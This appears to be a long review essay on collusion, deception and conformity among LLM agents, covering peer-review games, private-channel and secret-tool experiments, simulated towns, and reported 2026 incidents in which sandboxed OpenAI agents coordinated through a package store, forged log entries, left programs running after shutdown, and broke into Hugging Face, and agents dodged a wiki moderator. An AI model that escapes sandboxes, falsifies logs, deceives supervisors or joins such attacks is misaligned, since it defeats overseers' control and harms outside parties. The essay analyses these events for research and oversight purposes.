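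Reviewers also owe something to the person who relies on their verdicts. An acceptance is supposed to mean that the reviewer has read the log. If reviewers accept everything that sounds plausible, that person learns little from the second agent's review but may trust the work more because of it.

This is collusion if we define collusion by its effects, because the agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. But "collusion" also suggests a pact, and much of the evidence points to two agents breaking the rule separately. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary Qwen agents accepted without the log in 69% of their verdicts when paired with partners trained to keep rejecting, and in 72.5% when paired with ordinary partners, so the partner's verdicts hardly mattered. The word "pact" does fit the Gemini pairs that negotiated.

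Cahyono thinks it is reasonable for agents to start colluding as an adaptation, and that the problem is that they continue. A conscientious employee would instead tell the manager that the rule doesn't work, but the game gives agents no tool for that. Adding one would help to distinguish agents that want accurate reviews from those that want points.

### A private channel inside a team

The peer-review game gives both agents a reason to break the rules. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in teams whose instructions gave them no such reason. The agents allocated software tasks, scheduled meetings or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. They were all supposed to maximise one team score, and they discussed their plans in a shared channel before acting.

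The researchers gave two members of a team a second, private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had no private channel. For each agent, they calculated how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair had an advantage if this amount was smaller for its members than for the rest of the team. Separately, GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

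With ordinary instructions, the private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude, but the count is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to go up or down, it would go up in 11 or more models about a third of the time. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 of 19 models. By chance, 15 or more would increase about 1% of the time.

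Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from secrecy. Two agents that can exchange more messages will probably coordinate better, and the authors acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. In their example of a private message under ordinary instructions, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes that the two avoid duplicating work, which most managers would welcome.

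The agents' messages also didn't reliably predict their actions. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to collude but often don't carry out the plan. Across the 19 models, the pair's advantage and the judge's score were almost unrelated. An overseer who read only the messages could accuse a pair that did no harm, or miss one that gained an advantage without discussing collusion.

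An agent may fail to carry out a plan because it lacks the means, rather than because it had second thoughts. In the hospital task, the researchers told some pairs to damage the team's result even if doing so hurt them too. Pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies did considerable damage. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents in which each ran only a department did about as little harm as honest teams, probably because they controlled too little. The same agents might succeed with wider permissions.

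Agents in these tasks act only once, so they can't learn from the result in later episodes. The study therefore can't show whether collusion on paper would become actual collusion over a longer interaction, as the notes in the peer-review game did.

### Accepting a tool described as unfair

A team's designer may also offer agents the means to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept such an offer in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and the next player may challenge them. In Cleanup, players pick apples, but someone has to clean the river to keep the apples growing. The tools were a secret message channel with one other player and a set of secret strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and the agents could refuse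 it.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused both. But under a neutral wording, which kept the tools private but left out the adversarial language and the description of the advantage as unfair, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. When the wording left out only the description of the advantage as unfair, Qwen accepted the hints 86% of the time but never the channel, and Claude still refused both.

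The neutral offer also differs in that an agent told about a private channel by the game's designer may reasonably assume that the rules allow it. Accepting the neutral offer is therefore much weaker evidence of a willingness to cheat than accepting the explicit one. Still, Zeng and Rudzicz are right that a real attacker would use the neutral wording, and a model that refuses only when the wording hints at unfairness offers little protection.

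Wording could also make agents more likely to refuse. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the closed models and the larger open ones accepted at most 16% of the time. GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hints every time when instructed to maximise points and survival, but only 14% of the time without that instruction.

The researchers then studied play with four small open models. In Liar's Bar, agents with the secret channel challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Most of their messages revealed their cards, chose a target or promised not to challenge the partner. These agents clearly acted on their plans, perhaps because all they had to do was not challenge their partners.

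Four newer models were more selective about the unfair offer. Claude Sonnet 5 always refused it. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel but never accepted the hints. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time. When the offer was worded neutrally, all four models accepted the channel every time.

Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer to report publicly whether they had accepted it. When the observer could see only this report, Sonnet 5 always denied accepting, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did. When the observer could check the record, almost no agent lied. Some agents may have treated a false report as a legitimate move because the setting was a bluffing game. Sonnet 5 also usually denied accepting fair tools. Even so, an operator trying to learn which tools an agent has accepted should check the record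 instead of asking the agent.

### A worker and its supervisor

The agents in the peer-review game are equals with the same reward, but in many real teams one agent does the work and another supervises it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement with 11 models in *LH-DECEPTION*. A worker carries out a series of tasks under varying pressure, while a supervisor evaluates its progress, gives feedback and tracks how much it trusts the worker over time. A separate auditor then reads the whole history and marks where the worker deceived the supervisor.

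The workers deceived more under pressure, and how much they deceived varied by model. The auditor also found "chains of deception" that spanned several steps and would not appear in a single-exchange test.

The supervisor's trust consistently fell when workers deceived it, whereas agents in the peer-review game became more willing to accept each other's work over successive episodes. Feedback may explain this difference, since reviewers in that game learn each time that their suspicion was mistaken. But falling trust doesn't prove that the supervisor detected the lies, because poor work could lower it too. Comparing workers that fail honestly with workers that hide equally bad failures would show how much of the lost trust is due to deception.

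## Experiments with large groups and long-running simulated worlds

### Agreement without a leader or a reward

A group can converge on one choice even if nobody leads it and nobody gains from agreeing. Suppose 100 people each hold one of two meaningless letters, and occasionally one of them looks at what the others hold and chooses again. If 52 people hold the first letter and the next person picks it with a probability above 52%, the lead tends to grow, and a larger lead makes the next person even more likely to pick that letter.

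*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether language models behave this way. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, but its ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Each simulation starts with the agents split evenly between two letters. A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, gives it a list of the other agents and their current letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier choices, earn nothing by agreeing and aren't told to agree. The program also swaps the letters at random so that a model's preference for one of them can't decide the outcome.

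In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in none. To explain the difference, De Marzo and his co-authors define $m$ as the share of agents holding the first letter minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent picks the first letter is then approximately

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

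where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ is the majority force. At 0 the agent tosses a coin, and the higher it is, the more reliably the agent picks the more common letter. The table shows what the formula implies.

| Majority force | Chance of picking a letter that 60% hold | Where a large group settles | Chance of leaving a unanimous group |
|---|---|---|---|
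| 0.5 | 55% | Even split | 27% |
| 1 | 60% | Even split | 12% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% agree | 1.8% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% agree | 0.25% |

A lead grows only if the majority force is above 1, because a small majority otherwise attracts no more than its own share of new choices. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model fit this formula, but in the 2025 preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo did not and sometimes went against small majorities.

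### How large a group can agree

Unanimity takes more than a majority force of 1. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other letter with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. In a group of $N$ agents, about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ of them will dissent by the time each has chosen once, and this number falls below one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. A group of 50 needs a majority force of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

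For most models, the majority force falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises, so the two cross at a limiting group size. The estimated limit is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so its limit is unknown. Beyond the limit, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows exponentially with its size.

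Unanimity is a strict standard, though. At its limit of 30 agents, Llama 3 70B has a majority force of about 1.7, and the formula predicts that about 96% of the group will still agree, which would be more than enough to move a market price.

De Marzo and colleagues also report that the limit grows exponentially with a model's capability, measured by a multiple-choice exam. But GPT-4o's limit was less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, although the version of GPT-4o tested was a month newer. A curve fitted to so few old models is a poor guide to the models of 2026. The limits also don't apply directly to the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July 2026 security evaluation, because those agents had a task and could send each other messages.

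It is also unclear why the majority force falls in large groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents have trouble telling which letter is ahead in a long list when the lead is small. It reports that agents follow a 75–25 majority every time, at any group size. If so, the formula fails in large groups, because at a majority force near 1 it predicts that only 73% of choices would go to such a majority. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. Giving agents the two totals instead of the list would help settle this.

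### Conforming without signalling

A simple rule, "pick the more common letter, with occasional errors", would produce all these results. The agents had no payoffs and no memory for carrying out a plan, and nothing suggests that they chose letters to influence anyone. Researchers could test for an intention to influence others by telling some agents that nobody would see their choice. Agents that only conform would choose as before, so a change in choices would suggest that some agents had been trying to influence the others.

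Conformity can still do harm. An operator who asks 1,000 agents for a verdict and lets them see each other's answers may get one opinion repeated 1,000 times. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. De Marzo also described newer work in which agents that behave well individually settle into a bad shared state through conformity alone. Reversing the conditions that caused this shift did not simply undo it.

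### Naming conventions formed in pairs

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters as a "name". The letters had no prior meaning, as in Lewis's signalling games. If the two letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five meetings but knew nothing about the rest of the population.

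Whole populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Llama 2 agents took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents converged at a similar speed.

These agents had a reason to coordinate, but they seem to have done it by following a simple rule. In tests with only two letters, an agent that matched its partner in the first meeting kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that didn't match switched 97.3% of the time. The rule worked because the partners changed, although the prompt described 100 rounds with the same partner. With a fixed partner, two agents that both switched after every failure would have kept choosing different letters.

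Populations also favoured one letter over the other, even when individual agents had no measurable preference. Choosing between Q and M with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By the third meeting they picked it 56.3% of the time. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q in only 45%. Each extra choice of M made later agents more likely to succeed with M, so populations tended to settle on M.

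The paper says this collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. But Ashery and his co-authors found its source by testing single agents with different histories in their memory. A tester can therefore detect such a bias without running a population, but not by testing only agents with an empty memory.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Conventions were harder to overturn when they used the letter that populations favoured. Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure.

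The two extremes are not strictly comparable, since the Llama 3 populations had 48 agents with a memory of three meetings, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. A shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn, because an agent forgets its past successes sooner. Still, 2% of 48 is about one agent, so an attacker who controlled a single agent in that setting could have changed the behaviour of the whole population.

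### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Agents at work do much more than choose letters. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents live for 15 days. The agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as talking, publishing, searching the internet, trading credits, stealing, punching each other and burning buildings. They keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They must spend credits to restore their energy, and they die if their energy runs out. They can also pass laws, create new tools or remove an agent if 70% of them vote for it.

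The researchers ran five towns with the same roles and rules. Four used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models.

| Town | Alive at the end | New constitutional articles | Violations per 100 actions | Verified deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4 |
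| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model | 12 |

In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues describe the town as a stable deliberative democracy, but their own scale treats anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. The voting procedure may partly explain the high share. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, so later opponents might never have voted. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes. Agents could die only from lack of energy or by a vote, so these agents must have died because they failed to recharge, which is a failure of routine maintenance more than of cooperation.

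Almost all the verified deceptions in the Claude town were pleas for credits. An agent would tell several others that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, although the ledger showed that it still had some. The town's high count is weak evidence that Claude agents lie more, because a plea to five agents counts as five deceptions, and the classifier's 29 flags for this town came from only about six episodes. Eleven of those flags, which the table leaves out, came from openly declared experiments with false claims.

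The timing of the flags is more informative, because all 29 came on or after the tenth day of the log. A nine-day test would have recorded no crime and no flagged lies in the town. This is good evidence that behaviour can change late in a long run, although the change may have come from scarcer credits rather than from the agents themselves.

Agents also made many offers that never led to deals. The Grok agents alone offered to buy votes about 25 times, but the researchers could verify only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all five towns. An overseer who counted offers would greatly overestimate the number of deals, as with the "collusion on paper" that Nakamura and colleagues found.

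### Influence between model families

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the population around it, and call this "normative drift". Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions among other Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed none among other Claude agents, but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed town.

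The Claude increase comes from a single episode. Flora, a Gemini agent, had twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and twice burned the library. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. But nobody had burned anything in the all-Claude town, so Kade's clean record there doesn't show how it would have reacted to arson. An agent with a fixed tendency to retaliate would have produced both records without any drift in its norms.

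The change among Grok agents is larger, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of models from those of roles. Grok agents had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, whereas the Grok town's figure is an average over all ten. Gemini agents had some of the most combative roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. Roles don't explain everything, because this mediator committed only three violations, while the other two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation, so Grok agents in the mixed town may also have had less to retaliate against. Comparing each role with the same role in the other towns would separate some of these effects.

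### What one run can show

The researchers ran each town several times and say the overall pattern stayed the same, but they report figures for only one representative run of each. The five logs contain 70,489 actions, but the actions in a town influence one another, so each run counts as only one observation of whether Grok towns collapse. Even if three Grok towns in a row had collapsed, the true collapse rate could be 40%, which would produce that result about 6% of the time.

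One run can show the order of events, such as the arson coming before Kade's thefts, but not how well an operator could have predicted the outcome. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early warning looks feasible because the towns had diverged within a week. However, they identified this divergence after they knew how each town ended, and the Claude agents' flagged lies began only in the second week.

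The figures also depend on the story the agents were given. The prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways to restore an agent's "Influence", while adding that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool said to use it only if the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some of the difference in crime rates may therefore reflect how readily each model plays such a character. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) calls validation, or showing that a simulation matches what it is meant to represent, the central difficulty for such simulations.

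### Smaller groups with repeated trials

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the retitled version of their study of social-intelligence risks, used much smaller settings that could be run repeatedly. It examined 15 kinds of failure, some from conformity and others from incentives.

In one test, five agents worked in sequence to prepare a treatment plan. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. In ten runs, the last two agents never adopted the wrong plan. Describing the doctor as highly experienced in their prompts, with no other change, led them to adopt it in all ten runs, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong.

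Majorities had a similar effect. A moderator that initially preferred one repair plan heard from ten advisers, seven of whom favoured the other. It switched in all four runs where the majority was wrong and in three of the four where it was right. In another test, a summarising agent accepted a false news story in six of ten runs after seven of its ten sources had relied on popular outlets. The false story also had more likes and better-known publishers, so these, rather than the number of sources, may have persuaded the agent.

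Evidence of strategy is stronger when an agent can gain from what another agent believes. In a simulated exploration task, one drone knew the value of every target and reported the values to a second drone, which chose first. Both put the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values were false. In one example, the informed drone made the best target look worse in each of four rounds and then took it, earning 8 points to its partner's 4. The team's total of 12 was the most it could have earned with honest reports, but with those reports the partner could have chosen the best targets and earned the 8 points itself.

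Huang and colleagues also tested three sellers that could exchange messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt advised long-term thinking, and in three when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. With five runs per prompt, these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper also tested for collusion using only prices, although its definition of collusion requires sellers to deter each other from undercutting.

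In a third setting, three agents each needed ten hours on a shared computer that had only 20 cheap hours. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, agent A helped agent C and never helped agent B. C often returned the favour, once reasoning that "by reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance". When helping was free, A and C tended to finish their jobs while B could not. When helping cost $80, A stopped once it had nothing more to gain, and B got its turn. Conformity can't explain this change, because the fee altered what A could gain without altering what the other agents were doing.

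## Coordination observed outside controlled experiments

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In the simulated markets, researchers knew which sellers used an algorithm because they had written it. Real firms rarely disclose whether they use one. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but didn't know which stations had bought the software, or when.

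The researchers inferred that a station had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in its pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to a rival. For example, a station that had changed its price four times a day for years might abruptly start changing it ten times a day. Statisticians call such a jump a structural break, and new software is a likely cause. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software came onto the market, which supports the inference. The method must still have misclassified some stations, but random misclassification would normally make the measured effect too small.

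Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. If stations with growing demand were quicker to buy it, their margins (price minus cost) might have risen anyway. The study therefore relied on the part of adoption predictable from the decisions of each brand's headquarters. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so it is unlikely to be reacting to conditions at any one of them.

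Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), estimated the rise at 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted, and found that it didn't begin until about a year after the second station adopted.

The most likely explanation is that the software weakened competition between the stations that used it. If it had simply set better prices, for example by tracking demand through the day, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. Margins also did not rise when only one station in a pair adopted the software, which suggests that the gain depended on both using it.

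### What prices cannot reveal

At least three mechanisms could have caused this. In one, the programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues argued their simulated agents did. The year's delay fits gradual learning, although the simulated agents would have needed about eight years to learn this at one price change every five minutes.

The software may also have helped simply by reacting faster. If a petrol station can respond to a price cut within half a day rather than a full day, the daily discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A fixed rule such as "match any price cut at once" would achieve this without any learning. But such a rule should work immediately, so if this explanation is right, it was probably the managers rather than the software who needed the year to learn that price cuts no longer brought them customers.

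Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, discuss another possibility, in which the software's supplier acts as the hub of a cartel and the stations that buy it are the spokes. Rivals that follow the same supplier's recommendations could end up with high prices even if no station reacts to any other, as in Cao and Hu's model.

Investigators can't tell from price records alone which of these happened. They would need the code, the supplier's records, or an experiment like the forced price cuts in the simulations.

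### How 1,200 isolated agents found each other

Language-model agents leave better evidence because investigators can sometimes read both their messages and their private reasoning. The most detailed record comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the others.

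About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages in an internal software package store that all the sandboxes used. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

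ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability doesn't let anyone in. An agent with such a task posted the first message on a new message board, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, but the new one soon became much more popular. Choosing a board was a coordination game, because a board is more useful when more agents read it. The agents settled on one equilibrium without discussing which board to use.

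### A campaign against a check that did not exist

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer apparently checked only the flag. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the log of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag described itself as "poisoned", because the log would show that it had seen the flag.

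Any agent could have tested this belief by submitting, but submitting ended its run, so it couldn't report the result to the others. Some agents tried to get around this by leaving behind small programs to send information about the scorer to the board after they had shut down. One of these programs eventually revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. None is known to have revealed that the feared check was missing, and the agents spent days trying to defeat it.

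### Dividing the work

On the morning of 9 July, an agent joined the board with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became the board's main coordinator. It assigned agents to replace the target programs with versions that could be broken into as intended, or to tamper with the logs or the scoring. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Many of the agents it chose passed parts of the work to others.

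In a random sample of 30 agents, only nine had received an assignment that could be traced to this coordinator, so its control was limited. Agents often chose their own jobs and used a few shared words to avoid interfering with each other's work. "HOLD" was a request to wait, "VETO" blocked a plan, and the "owner" of a file was the only agent supposed to change it.

In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because doing so would break a rule. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and took their silence as consent. Agents also overwrote each other's work despite a hold, so the rules relied on agents choosing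 to follow them.

### Recruiting volunteers

Some experiments could ruin an agent's run. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and told those that were "poisoned" that they had nothing to lose. One agent promised to try to crash its own target program, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would save hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently went ahead. An earlier volunteer had tried to force its computing environment to restart and was not heard from again. The others then posted warnings against repeating the test.

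These sacrifices look generous, but most of them may have cost the agents very little. Let $p$ be a volunteer's remaining chance of passing its own task, $B$ the number of extra passes it expects the experiment to bring to others, and $w$ the weight it gives to another agent's pass relative to its own. Volunteering is worthwhile if

$$wB > p$$

If $p$ is 2% and the result would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, then $B = 3$ and any $w$ above 0.7% is enough. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, but gave in after reasoning that its own utility was probably already near zero. The agent that had first suggested leaving programs behind made a similar calculation, but deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

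The agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little free-riding. This is better evidence that the agents cared about each other's success. Reputation can't easily explain this behavior in agents whose runs were about to end. Training is a simpler explanation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but following this up was outside the investigators' remit. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they would have shared any trained inclination to help.

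### Deciding whom to trust

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action by a third. Agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages so that readers could check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published public keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages.

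A signature proves that the same agent sent two messages, but not that the messages are true or sensible. It also protects only readers who check it, and at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

The agents had a better way to test technical claims, which was to try them. One agent reported that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers, but hundreds of agents switched to the attack only after another had reproduced the result and posted its own version. Several other agents had found ways to falsify log entries before the popular method appeared, but two of them don't seem to have posted usable code, and their methods didn't spread. Claims that other agents could check apparently spread much faster than those they had to take on trust.

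### Joining the attack, and declining

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. After the first successful extraction, early on 11 July, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

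| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. When restricted to one main reason per agent, the classifier assigned the scorer to about 60% of the agents and solutions or records to about 30%. This makes sense because the agents could already calculate the answers and thought the scorer was the obstacle.

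Only a quarter of the agents had an assignment, so most seem to have joined after reading what others were doing. This resembles the conformity in De Marzo's experiments with letters, but the agents also had a practical reason to join, because the break-in had just succeeded. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling some agents about the break-in without telling them that hundreds had joined it.

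Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few declined. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a fourth vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person. Agents seldom tried to restrain each other in this way, although one objection was enough in this case.

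In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some wrote that this wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for a way.

The 90% figure describes agents that had already found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used it. Most of the others probably never came across it, so their absence is not evidence that they would have refused.

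### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a set covering over 90%, and the team learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own logs. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries. All the falsified entries the team found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more careful forgeries. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer and rarely thought about human investigators, but the investigators had to rely on the same logs.

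OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The team did not examine the company's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others. METR took no payment but used free computing worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

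There was too much material for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was summarising. The motives attributed to the agents and the impression of how well organised they were depend on its judgement. The message counts depend on it much less, and the investigators confirmed the coverage of the transcripts by tracing 100 random messages to their senders.

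### A German wiki as a message board

AI agents had already coordinated in public. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other independent researchers, known as the Nightingale collective, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which documents how agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki in May and June. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. The counts vary with the method, and one agent could use several names.

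*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes agents taking a test in which each had to look up five or six numbers on public statistics websites, with a wait of ten to ninety minutes between questions. Many agents had the same questions, and those further along posted the questions and answers on a wiki for those behind. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, but its wiki pages stayed readable for about two weeks, so the wiki served as a shared memory.

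A volunteer moderator tried to stop the agents by deleting their pages in alphabetical order. According to TechSpot, one agent noticed the order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, counts 62 cases in which agents re-created a page after the moderator had deleted it. Restoring a missing page takes little foresight, so the count mainly shows persistence. The backup page is better evidence of strategy because the agent that created it predicted what the moderator would do next.

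It is less clear how so many agents found the same obscure site. One reader claimed in a comment under the Nightingale report that each agent searched for a site that would accept its messages, that this wiki came up early in the search, and that researchers got a similar result with Kimi K2, a model from another company. A single comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, shared training data gave the agents a focal point, even across companies.

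The Nightingale researchers could read only the public posts, not the agents' reasoning, so they had less evidence than the METR team about whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule or what it hoped to gain. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), they also couldn't determine whether the tasks were part of training or evaluation. If the tasks were part of training, agents that copied correct answers from the wiki would have earned higher rewards, and the next version of the model would have been more inclined to look for such a board. An evaluation would not have changed the model's parameters.

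*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) soon reported more sites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data without authorisation. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new ones.

### How much of it was copying

De Marzo and colleagues used the wiki's edit history to reconstruct what each agent could have seen before it wrote. They found that agents chose pages, names and wording roughly in proportion to how often each option appeared in what they could see. If a page made up a fifth of the last 100 edits, the next agent had about a one in five chance of choosing it. The number of agents that had written there in the past mattered much less.

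A simple simulation reproduces this traffic. Each simulated agent opens a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. In the real data, 21% of pages drew at least five different names and 0.7% drew at least 40, compared with 19% and 0.5% in the simulation. Some pages became very popular without being better than the others, because each edit put a page back at the top of the list.

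For wording, the researchers use the formula

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of earlier uses on the page that took form $A$. The numbers $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the chances that an agent writes $A$ or $B$ when it sees only the other form. For the fourth question in a series, some agents wrote "R4" and others "#4". An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5% of the time. If the reverse chance is 4% and 80% of a page uses "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with a probability of $0.05 + 0.91 \times 0.8$, or 78%.

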